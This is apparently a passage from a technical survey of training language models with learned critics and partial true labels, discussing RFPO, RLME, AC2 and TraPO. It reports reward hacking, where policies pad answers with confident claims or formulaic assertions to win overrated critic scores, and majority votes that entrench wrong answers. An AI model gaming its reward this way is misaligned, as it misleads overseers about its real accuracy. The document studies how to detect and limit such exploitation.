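Replacing some of the critic's scores with true labels leaves some error in the reward, but it may still rank responses correctly. In the example with three possible responses, the critic scored the correct one at 0.9 and an overrated error at 1.0. Labels on just over 9% of rollouts would give the correct response the higher reward on average. With RFPO's cut-off, if a fraction p of rollouts have labels, an accepted correct response earns 1 and an accepted error earns 1 − p on average, so any labels favour the correct one. But a correct response that the critic rejects earns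 only p on average, so it beats an accepted error only if more than half of the rollouts have labels.

Neither method directly corrects errors on problems that can't be labelled. On these problems p is zero, so the policy trains on the critic's score alone. As with retraining, labels from other problems help only with mistakes the critic makes on both kinds of problem. Here, they also help only if the policy doesn't learn to treat the two kinds differently. A proof looks very different from an arithmetic problem, so a policy could stop padding its arithmetic with confident claims but keep padding its proofs.

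### Training with half, a tenth or a hundredth of the labels

Li and colleagues tested replacement with p = 0.5 for 330 steps, which used about 169,000 labels. Over the last ten evaluations, the policy averaged 23.1% on AIME 2026 and 74.5% on AMC 2023, about the same as supervised PPO on both. Its estimated chance of solving an AIME problem at least once in eight attempts was 39.1%, higher than when training used all the labels or none.

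The labels also reduced the drift in the reward. By the end of training, the share of responses that earned a reward was 1.3 points above the share that were correct, compared with 4.5 to 5.4 points in the label-free runs. Part of this reduction is automatic, because the labelled half has no gap. But the gap on the half the critic scored was also smaller, at 2.6 points. This suggests that the labels kept the policy from producing some of the responses the critic overrates.

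There was only one such run, and the label-free runs didn't collapse either, so the experiment can't show that labels prevent a collapse. Li and colleagues describe the fraction of labels as a continuous dial, but they tried only none, half and all. The labels also came from the problems the critic had trained on.

Rentschler and Roberts tested much smaller fractions of true labels with a reward that did collapse. Their method, reinforcement learning from meta-evaluation (RLME), rewards a solution by the log probability that a judge answers "Yes" when asked whether it is correct. When Qwen3-4B-Base judged its own solutions, RLME raised its accuracy on GSM8K from about 30% to above 90%, almost as quickly as true labels did. After much longer training, accuracy collapsed, and solutions became formulaic, repeated the final answer or asserted that it was the only logical conclusion.

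Rentschler and Roberts then included the reference answer in the judge's prompt for a random 10% or 1% of the problems. The judge still set the reward, but on those problems it could compare the solution with the reference answer. Accuracy stayed stable throughout the longer training with 10% and declined slightly with 1%.

It is surprising that 1% was nearly enough, since replacing 1% of a critic's scores would leave 99% of its expected error. Rentschler and Roberts suggest that the known answers anchor how the judge assesses correctness. The logarithm could also explain the result. Suppose that, without the answer, the judge assigns "Yes" a probability of 95% for one wrong solution and 99% for another. Their rewards differ by only 0.04. If the judge is given the answer and assigns 0.1% to a wrong solution and 99% to a correct one, the rewards differ by 6.9. With 1% of answers known, that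 difference averages 0.07 over all problems, which is still more than the policy could gain by making the first wrong solution as persuasive as the second. RLME also doesn't divide by the group's standard deviation, so the large differences keep their full weight.

RFPO's reward of 1 or 0 has no such amplification, so the 1% result is a poor guide to how many labels a frozen critic would need. The GSM8K problems were also all of one kind, so a habit unlearned on one problem could easily disappear from the rest.

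Adding a learned reward can make a policy less accurate even when every training problem has a label. In a reading-comprehension experiment, Rentschler and Roberts rewarded exact matches with the reference answer, then added a reward based on a learned judge's assessment of whether the passage supported the answer. As intended, this raised the score on a separate test of faithfulness to the passage from 61.8% to 70.4%. But average accuracy on the eight kinds of training question fell from 62.1% to 57.0%. On DROP, a set of questions that require reasoning over a passage, accuracy fell from 50.7% to 24.2%, below the untrained model's 33.3%.

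### Trusting the critic one problem at a time

Labels can also determine where to use a critic. In *Trust the Critic More*, Wen, Bailey and colleagues (2026) introduced Actor-Critic with Action Chunking (AC2), which uses its critic only on problems where the critic has recently been accurate. They trained a four-billion-parameter reasoning model on about 5,200 olympiad proof problems. The same model served as the critic, answering a prompt with a value from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1. If the policy had already solved a problem, the critic also saw that solution.

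For each training example, AC2 cuts an earlier attempt at a random point and generates 16 continuations. If the critic isn't yet reliable on the problem, every continuation runs to the end and gets a final grade. If it is reliable, each continuation stops after at most 10,000 tokens and the critic scores the unfinished proof. Each continuation's advantage is its grade or score minus the group's average.

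A problem must meet three conditions before the critic's scores count:

1. The critic's average error across all problems over the last five steps is below a general threshold.
2. Its most recent error on this problem is below a stricter threshold.
3. The policy has solved the problem at least once.

On a quarter of the problems that pass, AC2 still runs every continuation to the end. These audits show whether the critic is still accurate and give it final grades to learn from. On the other problems that pass, the critic learns from the average of its own later scores.

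Wen and colleagues evaluated the policy on 60 olympiad problems. GRPO's average score peaked at 18.50% after 120 steps. AC2 passed that score after 90 steps, with 2.5 times less computation for generating text, and later peaked at 20.57%.

The problem-by-problem test appears to matter more than the audits. Without audits, the score still peaked at 18.66%, though training was slightly less stable. Two further runs had neither audits nor groups of continuations on the problems that passed, and only one of them used the problem-by-problem test. At step 40, the run with the test relied on the critic for 18% of problems and scored 15.33%, while the run that relied on the critic for every problem as soon as the average error was low scored 13.10%. Even without audits, problems that failed the test still received final grades.

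The critic also needed a substantial amount of new work to evaluate. When continuations stopped after 2,000 tokens instead of 10,000, the score peaked at 16.62% and then fell to 13.57%. Even with the longer continuations, advantages from the critic had a correlation of only 0.39 with those from final grades. Some of that mismatch is unavoidable, because a promising unfinished proof can still go wrong.

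AC2 saves more computation than labels. By step 200, about 70% of sampled problems passed the test, but a quarter of those were audited, so nearly half of all groups still ran to the end. Every problem also had a reward available from the start. During training, a language model provided that reward by grading proofs without a reference solution or marking scheme, so the measured error was the critic's disagreement with another learned judge. The same model graded the final evaluation, this time with a reference solution and marking scheme.

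If a problem had no reward, AC2 would have no final grade to measure the critic's error against, so the problem could never pass the test. A trainer could instead measure the error on similar labelled problems, but would have to assume that the critic is equally accurate on the unlabelled ones. Wen and colleagues also point out that their test requires going through the same problems several times, which may be impractical with a very large training set.

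### Majority votes anchored by labels

Some methods use labels, without a critic, to decide which of the policy's own answers to trust. In majority voting, the policy answers a problem several times and the most common answer becomes the label. If three of the six wrong answers to 17 × 24 were 398, those three responses would be rewarded and the two correct ones would not. Training would then make 398 more common, so it would win the next vote by a larger margin.

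*TraPO* uses labelled problems to look for unlabelled problems whose majority answer is safe to learn from. On each pass through the data, it records how often the policy solves each labelled problem and how often its answers to each unlabelled problem agree with the majority. It then trains on the unlabelled problems whose records have the highest cosine similarity to the average labelled record.

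Suppose the success rate on labelled problems rises from 0.2 to 0.4 to 0.6. An unlabelled problem on which agreement rises from 0.3 to 0.5 to 0.7 has a similarity of 0.997. If agreement stays at 0.9 throughout, the similarity is 0.926, and if it falls from 0.7 to 0.5 to 0.3, the similarity is 0.763. The method therefore favours problems on which agreement rises at about the same pace as success on labelled problems. But agreement on a wrong answer can rise at that pace too, so a high similarity doesn't show that the answer is correct.

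With 1,000 labelled and 3,000 unlabelled problems, *TraPO* reached an average accuracy of 42.6% on six mathematics benchmarks. The best method without labels reached 38.3%, despite training on 45,000 problems. Training on the 1,000 labelled problems alone reached about 39.4%, so the unlabelled problems added 3.2 points. The selection was important, because simply combining labelled training with a reward for confident answers on the unlabelled problems added only 0.6 points.

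*TraPO*, using 4,000 labelled and 12,000 unlabelled problems, outperformed training on all 45,000 problems with labels. Labels can't be the only reason, since the fully supervised policy had more of them. Which problems a policy trains on probably matters too.

*GeoMin* is more like a critic, because its internal features can carry information about a response beyond the final answer. *TraPO*'s voting reward depends on comparing answers, so it doesn't extend naturally to proofs or essays, whereas a critic can score any text. But a vote changes with the policy and needs no separate value model.

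*TraPO* mainly compares its method with unsupervised, supervised and simple mixed training, and the RFPO experiments include no voting method. These experiments therefore don't show whether a given number of labels is more useful for training a critic or for selecting votes. A direct test would give both methods the same starting policy, labels and unlabelled problems.

### Choosing what to label

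When labels are expensive, choosing which problems to label at random may waste many of them. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* already favoured letting the agent choose which episodes to ask about. AC2 similarly uses most of its final grades on problems where the critic is inaccurate.

Labelling the responses the critic is least certain about could miss the most damaging errors. In the three-response example, starting with the scores closest to 0.5 would leave the overrated error until last. Labels near the cut-off help to set it, but finding the responses that a policy may exploit also requires labels at the top of the scale.

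Responses can have different chances of being labelled, as long as the trainer knows each response's chance and divides its added correction by it. The best audit rates are higher where the critic's error is likely to be large. Suppose a batch has 100 accepted responses and the trainer can audit 20 on average. Ten responses are of an unfamiliar kind, each with a 50% chance of being wrong, and the other 90 each have a 1% chance. Auditing all of them at a rate of 20% gives the total correction an average variance of 23.6. Raising the rate to 88% for the unfamiliar responses and lowering it to about 12% for the rest keeps the average at 20 audits and reduces the variance to 7.0.

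In practice the trainer has to guess where the errors are. Disagreement between critics or an unfamiliar last-layer representation could help, but both can miss an error that is common and shared by the critics. Every response therefore needs some chance of being labelled, even those that look routine. That chance shouldn't be too small, because a rare audit that finds an error has a very large effect on the update. Moya and colleagues leave the choice of which responses to audit as an open engineering problem.
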